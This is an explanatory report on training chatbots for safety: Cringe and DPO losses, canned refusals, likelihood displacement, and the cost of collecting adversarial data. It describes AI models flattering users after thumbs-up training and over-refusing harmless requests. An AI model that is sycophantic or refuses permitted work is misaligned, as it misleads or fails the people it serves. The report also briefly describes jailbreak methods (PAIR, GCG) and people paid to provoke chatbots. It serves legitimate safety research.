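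### Canned responses as positive and negative examples

The model became better at conversation but not safer. To test safety, the team sorted contexts from the deployment into four levels. At level 0, the original classifier had found no violations in the conversation. At levels 1 and 2, it had flagged at least 1% of messages, and at level 3 at least 5%. The reward model had rated the chatbot's original reply favorably at levels 0 and 1 and unfavorably at levels 2 and 3. Each model then generated new replies, and an updated safety classifier scored them.

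At level 3, the original model's replies were safe 64.2% of the time, compared with 59.8% after one round of training on positive and negative messages chosen by the reward model. Xu and colleagues offer two possible reasons: the reward model measured many things besides safety, and some of the messages it labeled good may have been unsafe.

They then added safety examples to this training in five ways:

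1. **Unsafe replies as negatives.** The classifier picked out unsafe chatbot messages, and the Cringe loss penalized them.
2. **One canned response as a positive.** The team replaced each unsafe reply with the same message, which called the subject sensitive and suggested another. This is the baked-in method that Xu and colleagues had introduced in 2020.
3. **Varied canned responses as positives.** The team used several templates and inserted a person or thing from the user's last message, so that the response had some connection to the context.
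4. **Varied canned responses as positives and negatives.** The same kind of response was a positive in unsafe contexts and a negative in safe ones, where the Cringe loss penalized it.
5. **Methods 1 and 4 together.**

| Safety examples added | Reward score | F1 | Safe replies, level 0 | Safe replies, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 17.48 | 97.8% | 59.8% |
| Unsafe replies as negatives | 71.3% | 12.27 | 98.0% | 64.8% |
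| One canned response as a positive | 39.7% | 13.82 | 100% | 99.4% |
| Varied canned responses as positives | 87.7% | 15.59 | 100% | 99.4% |
| Varied canned responses as positives and negatives | 90.4% | 17.18 | 100% | 99.6% |
| The same, plus unsafe replies as negatives | 88.8% | 17.35 | 100% | 99.8% |

Training the model only by penalizing unsafe replies improved safety only slightly and made its conversation much worse. The model often became incoherent, perhaps because it had too few examples of what to say about sensitive subjects. The replacement tokens that Cringe took from the model may also have been poor in these contexts.

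The result is much worse than the 94.5% that Adolphs and colleagues got from one round of Cringe, though the two tests used different models, contexts and classifiers. It is closer to the weak result that Zheng and colleagues got under deliberate provocation.

Using canned responses as positive examples produced nearly all of the safety improvement, raising the share of safe replies at level 3 from 59.8% to 99.4%. When there was only one canned response, the model overused it, and the reward score fell to 39.7%. Varying the wording mostly fixed this. Teaching the model not to use canned responses in safe contexts then brought the reward score back to 90.4% and recovered most of the lost F1, without reducing safety at level 3.

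The useful negative examples here were polite messages that didn't fit the context. Unlike training on matched pairs, this method kept roughly the same response and changed the context, which taught the model when to be cautious.

Using unsafe replies as negative examples also did much less harm once the model had canned responses to fall back on. In the fifth method, an unsafe context could have both a good and a bad response, as in a matched pair, although the Cringe loss still processed them separately. Safety at level 3 rose by 0.2 points and F1 by 0.17, while the reward score fell by 1.6 points. Xu and colleagues call this a slight further improvement, but it could equally be noise.

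### What the safety scores leave out

As in the original Cringe test, the classifier that graded the replies had also helped choose the training data, so the scores could miss any type of harm it did not recognize.

The team had retrained this classifier on labeled messages from the deployment. Its F1 score for identifying unsafe messages in that dataset rose from 51.4 to 98.4. F1 combines the share of unsafe messages that a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The original classifier was at a disadvantage because the dataset included messages it had misclassified. Scores on three of the four older datasets stayed about the same or rose slightly, but F1 fell from 86.2 to 78.7 on the fourth, which consists of remarks people wrote to fool classifiers.

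As in the 2020 experiments, a high safety score may also mean that the model constantly changes the subject. Many messages in an adversarial conversation are harmless, and the safety test did not penalize the model for refusing to discuss them. The reward score and F1 would show whether the model changed the subject too often in ordinary conversation, but the team did not report them separately for adversarial conversations.

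Changing the subject may also not be the best reply to abuse. In their 2020 review of earlier experiments, Xu and colleagues described one in which people preferred apologetic, emotionally aware replies to simple avoidance. In another, avoidance combined with asking for the user's name prevented further abuse most effectively.

Today's assistants may withhold useful help when they give a canned response. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as it safely could, with larger penalties for more harmful answers. Compared with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, GPT-5 was safer on requests that could have harmless or harmful purposes, and it was much more helpful.

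### The full-size model

For BlenderBot 3x, the team ran three rounds of Cringe training on the 175-billion-parameter model. Both the reward model and the updated safety classifier labeled the data, and the team discarded positive examples from users who had written unsafe messages. The training followed the general recipe for learning from conversations, and Xu and colleagues do not describe adding the canned-response examples, so the smaller model's 99.6% result should not be attributed to BlenderBot 3x.

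Crowdworkers then judged replies to contexts from 213 conversations:

| Model | Good replies | Inappropriate replies | Nonsensical replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 85.3% | 1.3% | 4.6% |
| BlenderBot 3x, one round | 88.7% | 1.3% | 6.0% |
| BlenderBot 3x, two rounds | 90.9% | 0.6% | 5.1% |
| BlenderBot 3x, three rounds | 94.4% | 0.4% | 2.5% |

This is the study's best evidence that the method works, because people judged the replies and the gains continued through all three rounds. But the extra rounds may not explain all of the improvement. After the first round, the team noticed that the reward model missed some bad responses, so they added rules to catch repeated phrases and missing punctuation, and used only labels with a probability above 80%.

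The safety result is weaker. This test used only contexts that the team deemed safe, so it does not show how BlenderBot 3x responds to provocation. The choice of base model could also make a difference of similar size. Two Llama models that the team trained on BlenderBot 3's original tasks, without the deployment data, gave inappropriate replies 0.6% and 0.9% of the time. However, they were much worse at conversation, with 72.3% and 75.8% good replies.

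The team also put BlenderBot 3x on the public website. Users liked 3.47% of its messages, compared with 2.12% for BlenderBot 3, and disliked 1.40%, compared with 1.63%. They marked 0.07% as inappropriate, down from 0.15%. Both models ran behind the updated classifier, so the classifier alone cannot explain the difference. But the test covered only 957 conversations, and the drop in messages marked inappropriate is probably based on no more than a couple of dozen reports. Users also called more of the new model's messages nonsensical (0.52%, up from 0.38%), whereas crowdworkers had found fewer nonsensical messages.

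### User feedback since BlenderBot 3x

Feedback is still scarce in conversations with newer assistants. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. About 82% of users' next messages expressed no opinion of the previous reply, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

In some of the negative messages, users complained about correct refusals. Peng and colleagues used another model to find and fix 572 labels that resulted from such complaints, in a dataset of about 186,000. On sensitive requests, a reward model with 4 billion parameters preferred the proper refusal in 28.5% of tests without this correction and 90.4% with it. But on harmless requests, the correction made the reward model prefer a helpful answer less often, in 72.0% of tests instead of 97.0%.

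Positive feedback can also be misleading. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. Several other changes may have contributed. Early users liked the update, which helped persuade OpenAI to release it.

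People may also thank an assistant that has failed them. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models every night on attempts that simulated users appeared to approve of. In a customer-service test where customers could not see whether the model had completed a task, 80% of its training examples were failures for which the customer had thanked it.

What users write can be more informative than a thumbs down, but researchers disagree about how much it helps. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that training on the content of users' complaints improved answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that the usual tests miss some of the benefit. In its experiments, feedback helped models fix specific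 problems, but language-model judges often preferred the uncorrected answer.

Two members of the BlenderBot 3x team later helped develop a way to turn written complaints into preference pairs. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite its reply in light of the user's next message, then used DPO to train it to prefer the new reply to the old one. About 27% of user messages in WildChat contained suitable feedback. The team discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original and found this filtering essential. It is especially important for safety, because a user who objects to a refusal may be asking for a more harmful reply.

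## What does a matched good response add?

A second response to the same context lets training compare the two and make smaller updates once the model clearly favors the better one. In the most direct test, training on the same human preferences produced a better model when it compared the responses than when it treated each one separately. That test measured general helpfulness, not safety.

Pairwise losses can also fail when every label is correct. Training can widen the gap in probability between the good and bad responses while making both less likely. In one experiment, two models trained only to refuse harmful requests refused far fewer of them after training.

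### The Pairwise Cringe loss

The original Cringe loss never compares a good response with a bad one, so it can spend as much effort on contexts where the model already prefers the good response as on those where it does not. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, added the missing comparison. For a context x, a better response y⁺ and a worse response y⁻, they define a margin:

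M = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A gate then turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1:

g = σ((b − M) / τ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The value of b sets the margin at which the gate is half open, and τ sets how gradually it closes. The gate multiplies the original, binary Cringe loss:

L = g · [cross-entropy(y⁺) + α · Cringe(y⁻)]

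In the driving-test example, the better response is the sympathetic reply and the worse one is the insult. With b = 0 and τ = 1, the gate works like this:

| What the model currently favors | Margin M | Gate g |
|---|---|---|
| The insult is about 55 times likelier | −4 | 0.98 |
| Both are equally likely | 0 | 0.50 |
| The sympathetic reply is about 55 times likelier | +4 | 0.02 |

Training therefore concentrates on contexts where the model would still rather give the insult. The gate also adds a second source of pressure, because the margin itself depends on the model's weights. By the product rule, the gradient of the loss is

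∇L = g · ∇L(binary) − L(binary) · g(1 − g)/τ · ∇M

The first term is ordinary Cringe training scaled by the gate, and it works token by token. The second term increases the margin between the two whole responses.

One weakness is that the margin depends on length. A long reply contains more tokens than a short insult, so its total probability is usually lower even if the model is good at writing such replies. The code printed with the paper avoids this by averaging over tokens. The experiments probably used totals, though, because one version trained only on pairs with margins of −10 or less, and a per-token average would almost never fall that low.

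### The DPO loss

DPO also widens the gap between two responses, but it measures the gap against a reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the model from before DPO training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the loss as

L = −log σ(β · [log(p(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(p(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x))])

Here p is the model in training and p_ref is the reference model. The setting β, often 0.1, controls how strongly the method discourages the model from moving away from the reference.

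The derivation explains why DPO needs two responses to the same context. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r, and that a person prefers y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). Earlier methods trained a reward model to estimate r. They then trained the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty, weighted by β, for departing from the reference. The ideal model under those rules is

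p(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The term Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean adding up every possible response to the context, which is impractical. But rearranging the formula gives

r(x, y) = β log(p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Two responses to the same context have the same Z(x), so subtracting one reward from the other cancels it and leaves the DPO loss. Z(x) would not cancel with a single labeled response or with two responses to different contexts.

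Each training step raises the log-probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one, both with a weight of

β · σ(−β · growth in the gap since training began)

The sigmoid factor in DPO's gradient starts at 0.5. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.02 only after the gap between the two responses has grown by 40 units of log-probability, so DPO can keep widening the gap long after the model prefers the better response. Still, Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without this weighting. The reference model also addresses the length problem, because long and short responses start with the same score.

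| Method | What it raises | What it lowers | When the pressure fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Cringe | Each token of a good response, and likely substitutes for bad tokens | Each token of a bad response | For each bad token, as it becomes less likely than its substitute |
| Pairwise Cringe | The same tokens, plus the better response as a whole | The same tokens, plus the worse response as a whole | As the better response becomes likelier than the worse one |
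| DPO | The better response as a whole | The worse response as a whole | As the gap grows beyond the reference model's gap |

Both versions of Cringe include a cross-entropy term that rewards the model for making the better response likely in its own right, whereas DPO rewards it only for widening the gap in likelihood between the better and worse responses.

### The same preferences with and without pairing

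Xu and colleagues compared the methods on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for training models to follow instructions. They started with a seven-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers, then trained it on 10,000 human preference pairs. For binary Cringe, they labeled the preferred response in each pair good and the other bad. The paired and unpaired methods therefore used the same contexts, responses and human judgments.

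In a second round, the new model wrote four responses to each of 20,000 further instructions. A reward model picked the best and worst of each four, and the team trained again on the old and new pairs together. PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that also relies on a reward model, served as another comparison. The scores show how often a language-model judge preferred each model's answer to that of an older OpenAI model, over 805 instructions:

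| Method | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers only | 36.7% | – |
| Binary Cringe | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| Pairwise Cringe with an on/off gate | 47.8% | 49.9% |
| PPO | 48.5% (no separate rounds) | – |
| DPO | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| Pairwise Cringe | 52.0% | 54.7% |

Pairing raised the win rate by 6.1 points in the first round and 7.0 in the second. Switching off pairs that the model already ranked correctly explains only part of the gain, since an on/off gate added 1.9 points in the first round. The gradual gate added another 4.2 points, perhaps because only a gradual gate puts the extra pressure on the margin. The lead over DPO is less certain, because it shrank to 1.1 points when DPO also had a second round, and a difference that small over 805 instructions could be chance.

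The comparison probably exaggerates what pairing would add to safety data. The worse of two answers to an ordinary instruction is often acceptable, so calling it bad gives binary Cringe many misleading labels. Safety data should have less of this problem, because an insult is bad whether or not it is paired with a kinder reply. The misleading labels may also be reflected in the best setting for α. Training worked best here with α at only 0.005 to 0.01, which puts very little weight on the "bad" responses, while Adolphs and colleagues tried values of 0.5 to 5 in their safety tests.

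A second experiment used responses that really were bad, because they repeated themselves. The team had a small model, GPT-2 Medium, continue passages of web text and automatically built 49,285 pairs of responses. The worse response in each pair repeated at least one three-word sequence, and the better one came from a search that blocked such repeats. Before training, the model's responses contained an average of 15.2 repeats, compared with 0.9 in human text.

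After one round, binary Cringe cut the repeats to 1.18 and Pairwise Cringe to 1.39, so pairing did not help the model avoid the unwanted behavior. It did help quality, measured by F1, the word overlap with human text, which fell from 0.1165 to 0.1125 with binary Cringe but rose to 0.1236 with Pairwise Cringe. After two rounds, Pairwise Cringe and DPO both came close to the human rate of repetition and improved on the original F1. Binary Cringe was slightly further from the human rate and did not improve on the original F1.

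Neither experiment measured safety. The repetition test is closer to safety training because its labels mark a definite fault. Its results suggest that a matched good response may do more to improve what the model says in place of the fault than to remove the fault itself.

### How both responses can become less likely

DPO rewards only the gap between the good and bad responses, so it can widen that gap while making the good response less likely. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured this in a model with 410 million parameters, trained on Anthropic's public data on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. DPO lowered the log-probability of the worse responses by 26.35 and that of the better ones by 11.90. The gap grew by 14.45, but a fall of 11.90 makes a response about 150,000 times less likely. The log-probability of the outputs the model already favored most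 rose by 5.85. This is an example of the squeezing effect, which is also a risk when training on negative responses alone.

The logarithm in the loss makes this outcome more likely, because cutting the worse response's probability from 2% to 1% widens the gap as much as raising the better one's from 40% to 80%. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that pushing the worse response's probability toward zero makes the loss small whatever happens to the better one.

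In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred responses. It is harmless if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, such as a reworded refusal. They call it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse responses.

In a deliberately simple experiment, researchers had a model say in one word whether it agreed with a statement, and trained it on a single statement to prefer "No" to "Never". In the one-billion-parameter OLMo model, the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01. Within five training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 40 percentage points on average.

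However, the shift to "Yes" was temporary. By step 25, most of the probability had moved to variants of "no" with different capitalization or spacing, and "Yes" was no longer among the three biggest gainers in any run. The experiment shows that training on a correct preference can push a model toward the opposite answer, at least temporarily.

A simplified example shows why this can happen. A language model computes a word's logit by multiplying its internal state by a set of numbers that represents the word. Suppose each word has just one number, which is −2 for "Yes", 2 for "No" and 3 for "Never". To favor "No" over "Never", a DPO step moves the internal state in the direction of the difference, 2 − 3 = −1. The logits then change by these amounts:

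| Word | Its number | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | −2 | +2 |
| "No" (preferred) | 2 | −2 |
| "Never" (not preferred) | 3 | −3 |

"No" gains one point on "Never", but both fall and "Yes" rises, because moving from a strong denial toward a milder one also moves toward agreement. Razin and colleagues prove a similar result for real models, which use thousands of numbers per word, under the simplifying assumption that training can adjust the internal states directly. The more similar the model's internal states are for the two responses, the more the preferred response's probability tends to fall.

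For longer responses, they measure similarity with a score called CHES. If H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the two responses, then

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

They ranked the pairs in a general preference dataset by this score and trained models on 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking. Training on pairs with low scores made the preferred responses more likely, but as the score rose, the preferred responses lost more probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other predicted almost none of this change. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several teams have attributed displacement to pairs of similar responses, though they measured similarity differently.

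### When training to refuse reduces refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could make a model less safe. They used two models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two responses to each of about 370 training requests, and a judge model identified the refusals. The researchers ranked refusals above other responses and used a reward model to break ties.

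Training on these pairs with DPO cut Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on requests outside the training set. The training included no competing goal, such as helpfulness, that might explain the drop.

For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals. This report counts these as preference pairs but not matched pairs, because the worse response was also safe. Training the model to prefer one refusal to another lowered the probability of refusing at all. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences were not the cause. Pairs of two harmful responses also lowered the probability of refusing when the team trained on them separately.

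Pairs with a clearer contrast avoided the problem. When the team switched to human-labeled pairs, each with a refusal and a harmful response to the same request, neither the probability of the preferred responses nor the refusal rate fell. Keeping only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate. Both comparisons are flawed, because training on the human-labeled pairs used a lower learning rate, and training on the filtered set, which contained only about 18 pairs, was much shorter. But together with the separate tests on similar pairs, they are good evidence that a safety pair should contain one response that is clearly safe and one that is clearly not.

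Refusals can also fall because the preference data is about something other than safety. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers, lowered refusals of harmful requests by 9.1 percentage points. The drop was 6.8 points for models whose final stage of pretraining had used safety-related text.

DPO may teach a model when to refuse without teaching it to write good refusals. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes training a model to refuse harmful requests in Hausa. After fine-tuning on good refusals alone, 32% or 45% of the model's refusals were rated high or medium quality, depending on the training data. Adding DPO reduced refusals of harmless requests to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful one, but 94% to 95% of its refusals were now rated low quality.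 A clumsy refusal can satisfy the DPO loss as long as the model prefers it to compliance.

### Keeping the good response likely

The simplest remedy is to add a cross-entropy loss on the better response, as Pairwise Cringe does. In the refusal experiment, this stopped DPO from reducing refusals, though filtering the pairs improved refusals more. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the fall in the likelihood of preferred responses was largely absent with such a term, but it did not run the same training without the term.

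Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, went further and used a separate loss term for each response. They noted that DPO almost stops raising the probability of the safe response once the gap between the two responses is large, even if the safe one is still unlikely. Their method, DOOR, trains on the safe response with cross-entropy and penalizes the harmful one separately, so the safe response is still directly reinforced however unlikely the harmful one becomes. They also placed the beginnings of harmful answers before some refusals, so that the model would learn to stop partway through a harmful answer.

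Gate-DPO, the method of Mouiche and Bahi, reduces the pressure on the worse response when that response is already unlikely. It multiplies the worse response's part of the DPO loss by

gate = σ(50 · (s − 0.10))

where s is the average probability of the response's tokens (a geometric mean). The gate is nearly fully open at s = 0.2 and nearly closed at s = 0. Pairwise Cringe closes its gate on both responses at once, whereas Gate-DPO leaves the better response's part unchanged.

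In the 410-million-parameter model, the better responses gained 1.17 in log-probability, whereas with DPO they lost 11.90. Unrelated responses lost 1.42, compared with 27.55 with DPO. The gap between better and worse responses grew by only 8.48, compared with 14.45 with DPO, so a larger gap does not necessarily mean better training. Cal-DPO, an earlier variant, did almost as well, with a gain of 1.03 for the better responses. These experiments measured probabilities and general response quality, but did not test whether the models became safer.

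### Balanced DPO

New DPO variants are common, and claims that they improve on plain DPO deserve some caution. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison in which none of 20 variants beat plain DPO after a correction for the number of tests. There are reported safety results for two recent variants.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that DPO overfits when the model "understands" one response in a pair much better than the other. They measure this with mutual information:

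I(x, y) = H(y) − H(y | x)

H is the model's average uncertainty about the next token, calculated first without the context and then with it. The measure is high when the context makes the response much more predictable. For harmful requests, the safe response usually scored higher than the harmful one, perhaps because cautious replies resemble one another more than harmful ones do.

To test the diagnosis, the team divided 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, into a more balanced half and a less balanced half. Training with DPO on the less balanced half produced a larger gap but less safe models. Mistral-7B gave safe responses more often when trained on the more balanced half than on the other half, by 1.28 percentage points on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and by 4 points on the harmful requests in another test, XSTest.

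Balanced DPO multiplies the two halves of the loss by different weights:

- weight on the better response = 2 · I(worse)^α / (I(better)^α + I(worse)^α)
- weight on the worse response = 2 · I(better)^α / (I(better)^α + I(worse)^α)

With the recommended α of 1.5, if the safe response has twice the mutual information of the harmful one, the weights are 0.52 and 1.48. A further scaling factor keeps each training step about as strong as in ordinary DPO.

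The table gives the share of harmful requests that got a safe response. In PAIR, another model repeatedly rewrites a request to get past the safeguards. GCG adds a computer-generated string of text to the request.

| Model and test | Before training | DPO | Balanced DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, StrongREJECT | 80.5% | 84.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2-7B, PAIR | 58.0% | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2-7B, GCG | 97.4% | 93.5% | 98.6% |
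| Mistral-7B, StrongREJECT | 47.1% | 70.3% | 73.5% |
| Mistral-7B, PAIR | 32.0% | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Mistral-7B, GCG | 77.0% | 65.3% | 81.8% |
| Vicuna-7B, StrongREJECT | 67.5% | 78.9% | 85.6% |
| Vicuna-7B, PAIR | 44.0% | 56.0% | 58.0% |
| Vicuna-7B, GCG | 75.4% | 90.5% | 90.9% |

Balanced DPO did better than DPO in every row, and scores on mathematics and general knowledge barely changed. But some of the differences are tiny. The PAIR test used 50 requests, so the improvement from 76% to 80% comes from two requests.

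The explanation is also less certain than the improvement. On StrongREJECT, Qwen scored 84.0% with DPO, 85.3% with only the weights added, 86.6% with only the scaling factor added, and 92.0% with both. For a typical harmful request, the weights reduce the push toward the safe response and increase the push against the harmful one, which is roughly the opposite of what Gate-DPO does. If displacement were the main threat to safety here, Balanced DPO should have made the model less safe.

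The eight tests also did not include harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, so some of the gain could come from refusing too much.

### Suan

Suan, introduced by Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, aims to prevent that kind of over-refusal. With their recommended settings, the loss is

L = −log σ(M + 1) + 0.1 · Σ log cosh(½ · log(p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)))

M is the same margin as in Pairwise Cringe, and the sum is over both responses. The first part widens the gap with a weight of σ(−M − 1), which is the Pairwise Cringe gate with b = −1 and τ = 1. This weight falls to 0.02 once the better response is about 20 times as likely as the worse one, so Suan nearly stops widening the gap much sooner than DPO usually does.

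The second part is zero when a response is as likely as under the reference model, and it grows if the response becomes more or less likely. A fall in the good response's likelihood therefore adds to the loss even if the gap is growing. In training runs with Gemma-2, the preferred responses became much less likely under DPO, but Suan largely prevented this.

Cherednichenko and Klypa trained eight open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, first on general instructions and then on safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They also tested IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap instead of an ever larger one. Averaged over the eight models, their results are:

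| Method | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, SORRY-Bench | Harmless requests refused, XSTest | Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench | Helpfulness (1–5), AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction training only | 39.6% | 39.3% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.31 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 4.1% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.93 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 29.9% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 4.30 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 10.1% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.37 |

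Plain DPO resisted harmful requests better than Suan, which the paper presents as an advance in safety. Across four sets of harmful requests and eight models, DPO had the lower attack success rate in 31 of 32 comparisons. Suan achieved most of DPO's reduction in attack success while refusing far fewer harmless requests. Which method is preferable depends on how much harm a successful attack could do.

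The comparison may somewhat overstate Suan's advantage. Cherednichenko and Klypa chose Suan's settings based partly on tests that also appear in the results, and used default settings for the other methods. But when they varied β on one of the models, Suan was more helpful than DPO and refused fewer harmless requests at every value they tried.

DPO made these models refuse too much, whereas it made the models of Razin and colleagues refuse too little. This may be because each pair here contained a safe response and an unsafe one, while most pairs in the earlier experiment contained two refusals. The good response can still lose probability when the pairs are clear, but in these tests that made the models less helpful, not less safe.

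## Why is it expensive to have people write and label the responses?

The clearest training pairs contain one safe and one unsafe response to the same context, but these pairs are rare in ordinary conversation. Someone has to find or provoke the unsafe response, supply a safe one that fits the context, and have several people judge both. Each step wastes some work, because chatbots seldom give unsafe responses unprovoked, many unsafe remarks have no safe rewording, and people often disagree about what is unsafe.

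Published prices range from about $0.07 for a rewritten sentence to $1.50 or more for a hostile conversation with a chatbot. The lowest prices depend partly on very low pay. In the one large project with a published estimate of the full cost, workers' pay was at most about a tenth of the total.

### How five projects divided the work

In 2020, Xu and colleagues paid people to provoke chatbots and label the replies, creating the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset. For *ProsocialDialog*, Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 play a user who says something unethical and paid people to write constructive replies. For *ParaDetox*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) paid people to rewrite toxic internet comments in neutral language.

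The other two projects collected rankings. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic's workers provoked a model and picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn. For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) had models write most of the requests and all of the responses, which a team of more than 28 people then labeled and ranked with help from AI.

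| Dataset | Size | Source of unsafe text | Source of safe text | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 5,784 conversations | Chatbots and the people provoking them | The same chatbots and people | Binary labels |
| ProsocialDialog | 58,137 conversations | GPT-3, playing the user | People | Positive responses to unsafe contexts |
| ParaDetox | 12,610 toxic sentences with 20,437 rewrites | Internet comments | People | Toxic and neutral versions of a sentence, with no context |
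| Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons | About 44,000 comparisons | Provoked models | The same models, but a pair may contain no safe reply | Preference pairs |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 265,000 labeled responses, 166,800 comparisons | Models | Models | Binary labels and preference pairs |

None of these projects had people write a safe alternative to a chatbot's unsafe reply, although that would be the most direct way to make a matched pair. ParaDetox comes closest, but its sentences are not part of a dialogue. ProsocialDialog has good replies but no bad ones, because the unsafe lines come from the user. Developers can extract matched pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF by selecting comparisons in which one response is labeled safe and the other unsafe.

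### How many replies people would have to read

In the BlenderBot 3 data, crowdworkers judged 0.59% of the chatbot's replies inappropriate in standard conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones. At these rates, a developer who wanted 10,000 unsafe replies would need people to read about 1.7 million randomly chosen replies from standard conversations, or about 420,000 from adversarial ones. Having three people judge each reply would triple the number of judgments.

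Paying people to provoke chatbots produces offensive replies at a far higher rate. The figures for the ten chatbots in Bot-Adversarial Dialogue add up to about 9,200 offensive replies out of 38,900, or 24%.

Published prices for a single judgment differ by a factor of about 300. In 2022, Logacheva and colleagues paid $0.01 for 12 judgments of whether a short sentence was offensive. Workers on the *CrossNews-UA* dataset (2025) received $0.26 for each pair of news articles they compared for similarity, a task that is unrelated to safety and takes longer than reading one reply. A price of $0.083 is probably more realistic, assuming 20 seconds per judgment and $15 an hour, the average pay on ProsocialDialog.

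| Source of the replies | Share unsafe | Replies to read | Judgments | Cost at $0.00083 each | Cost at $0.083 each | Cost at $0.26 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conversations | 0.59% | 1.7 million | 5.1 million | $4,200 | $424,000 | $1.3 million |
| Adversarial conversations with the public | 2.4% | 417,000 | 1.25 million | $1,000 | $104,000 | $325,000 |
| Paid provocation | 24% | 42,000 | 127,000 | $110 | $11,000 | $33,000 |

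The bottom row leaves out the cost of the hostile conversations. Anthropic paid $1.50 to $1.90 for each one, which typically contained about four replies to judge, so 42,000 replies would add roughly $16,000 to $20,000. At the middle price, the total would be about $30,000, compared with $424,000 for random labeling.

The rows aren't directly comparable because the provoked chatbots were older than BlenderBot 3 and the workers followed different instructions. But the gap is large enough to explain why developers rarely look for unsafe replies by labeling random samples.

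Another way to save money is to run every reply through a safety classifier and have people check only the ones it flags. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. In standard conversations, about a fifth of the flagged replies would be unsafe, so people would have to check about 52,000 replies instead of 1.7 million. However, they would never see the 20% of unsafe replies that the classifier misses.

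### Provoking a chatbot

Workers on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue talked naturally with a chatbot for 14 turns while trying to goad it into saying something offensive. They marked each reply safe or unsafe. If they marked a reply unsafe, they also guessed how many people would also consider it unsafe, from almost nobody to more than half the population. Three other workers then checked the labels.

*LaMDA* (2022), a report on a Google chatbot, includes instructions that limit how long workers spend on a conversation that produces no unsafe replies. Workers were to try to provoke the chatbot on every turn, and stop after five exchanges if they had received an unsafe reply by then, or after ten if they had not. They had the option of suggesting a better response, which would complete a matched pair.

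Anthropic showed two replies at each turn. This doubled the chances of a harmful reply and produced a preference pair at the same time.

As chatbots become safer, people need more attempts to provoke each offensive reply. In Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, 29% of replies from the plain 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot were offensive, compared with 10% when a safety classifier screened them. At those rates, collecting 10,000 offensive replies would take about 34,000 replies from the plain chatbot and 101,000 from the screened one. Xu and colleagues caution that the workers' skill changed during the project, so the two rates are not strictly comparable.

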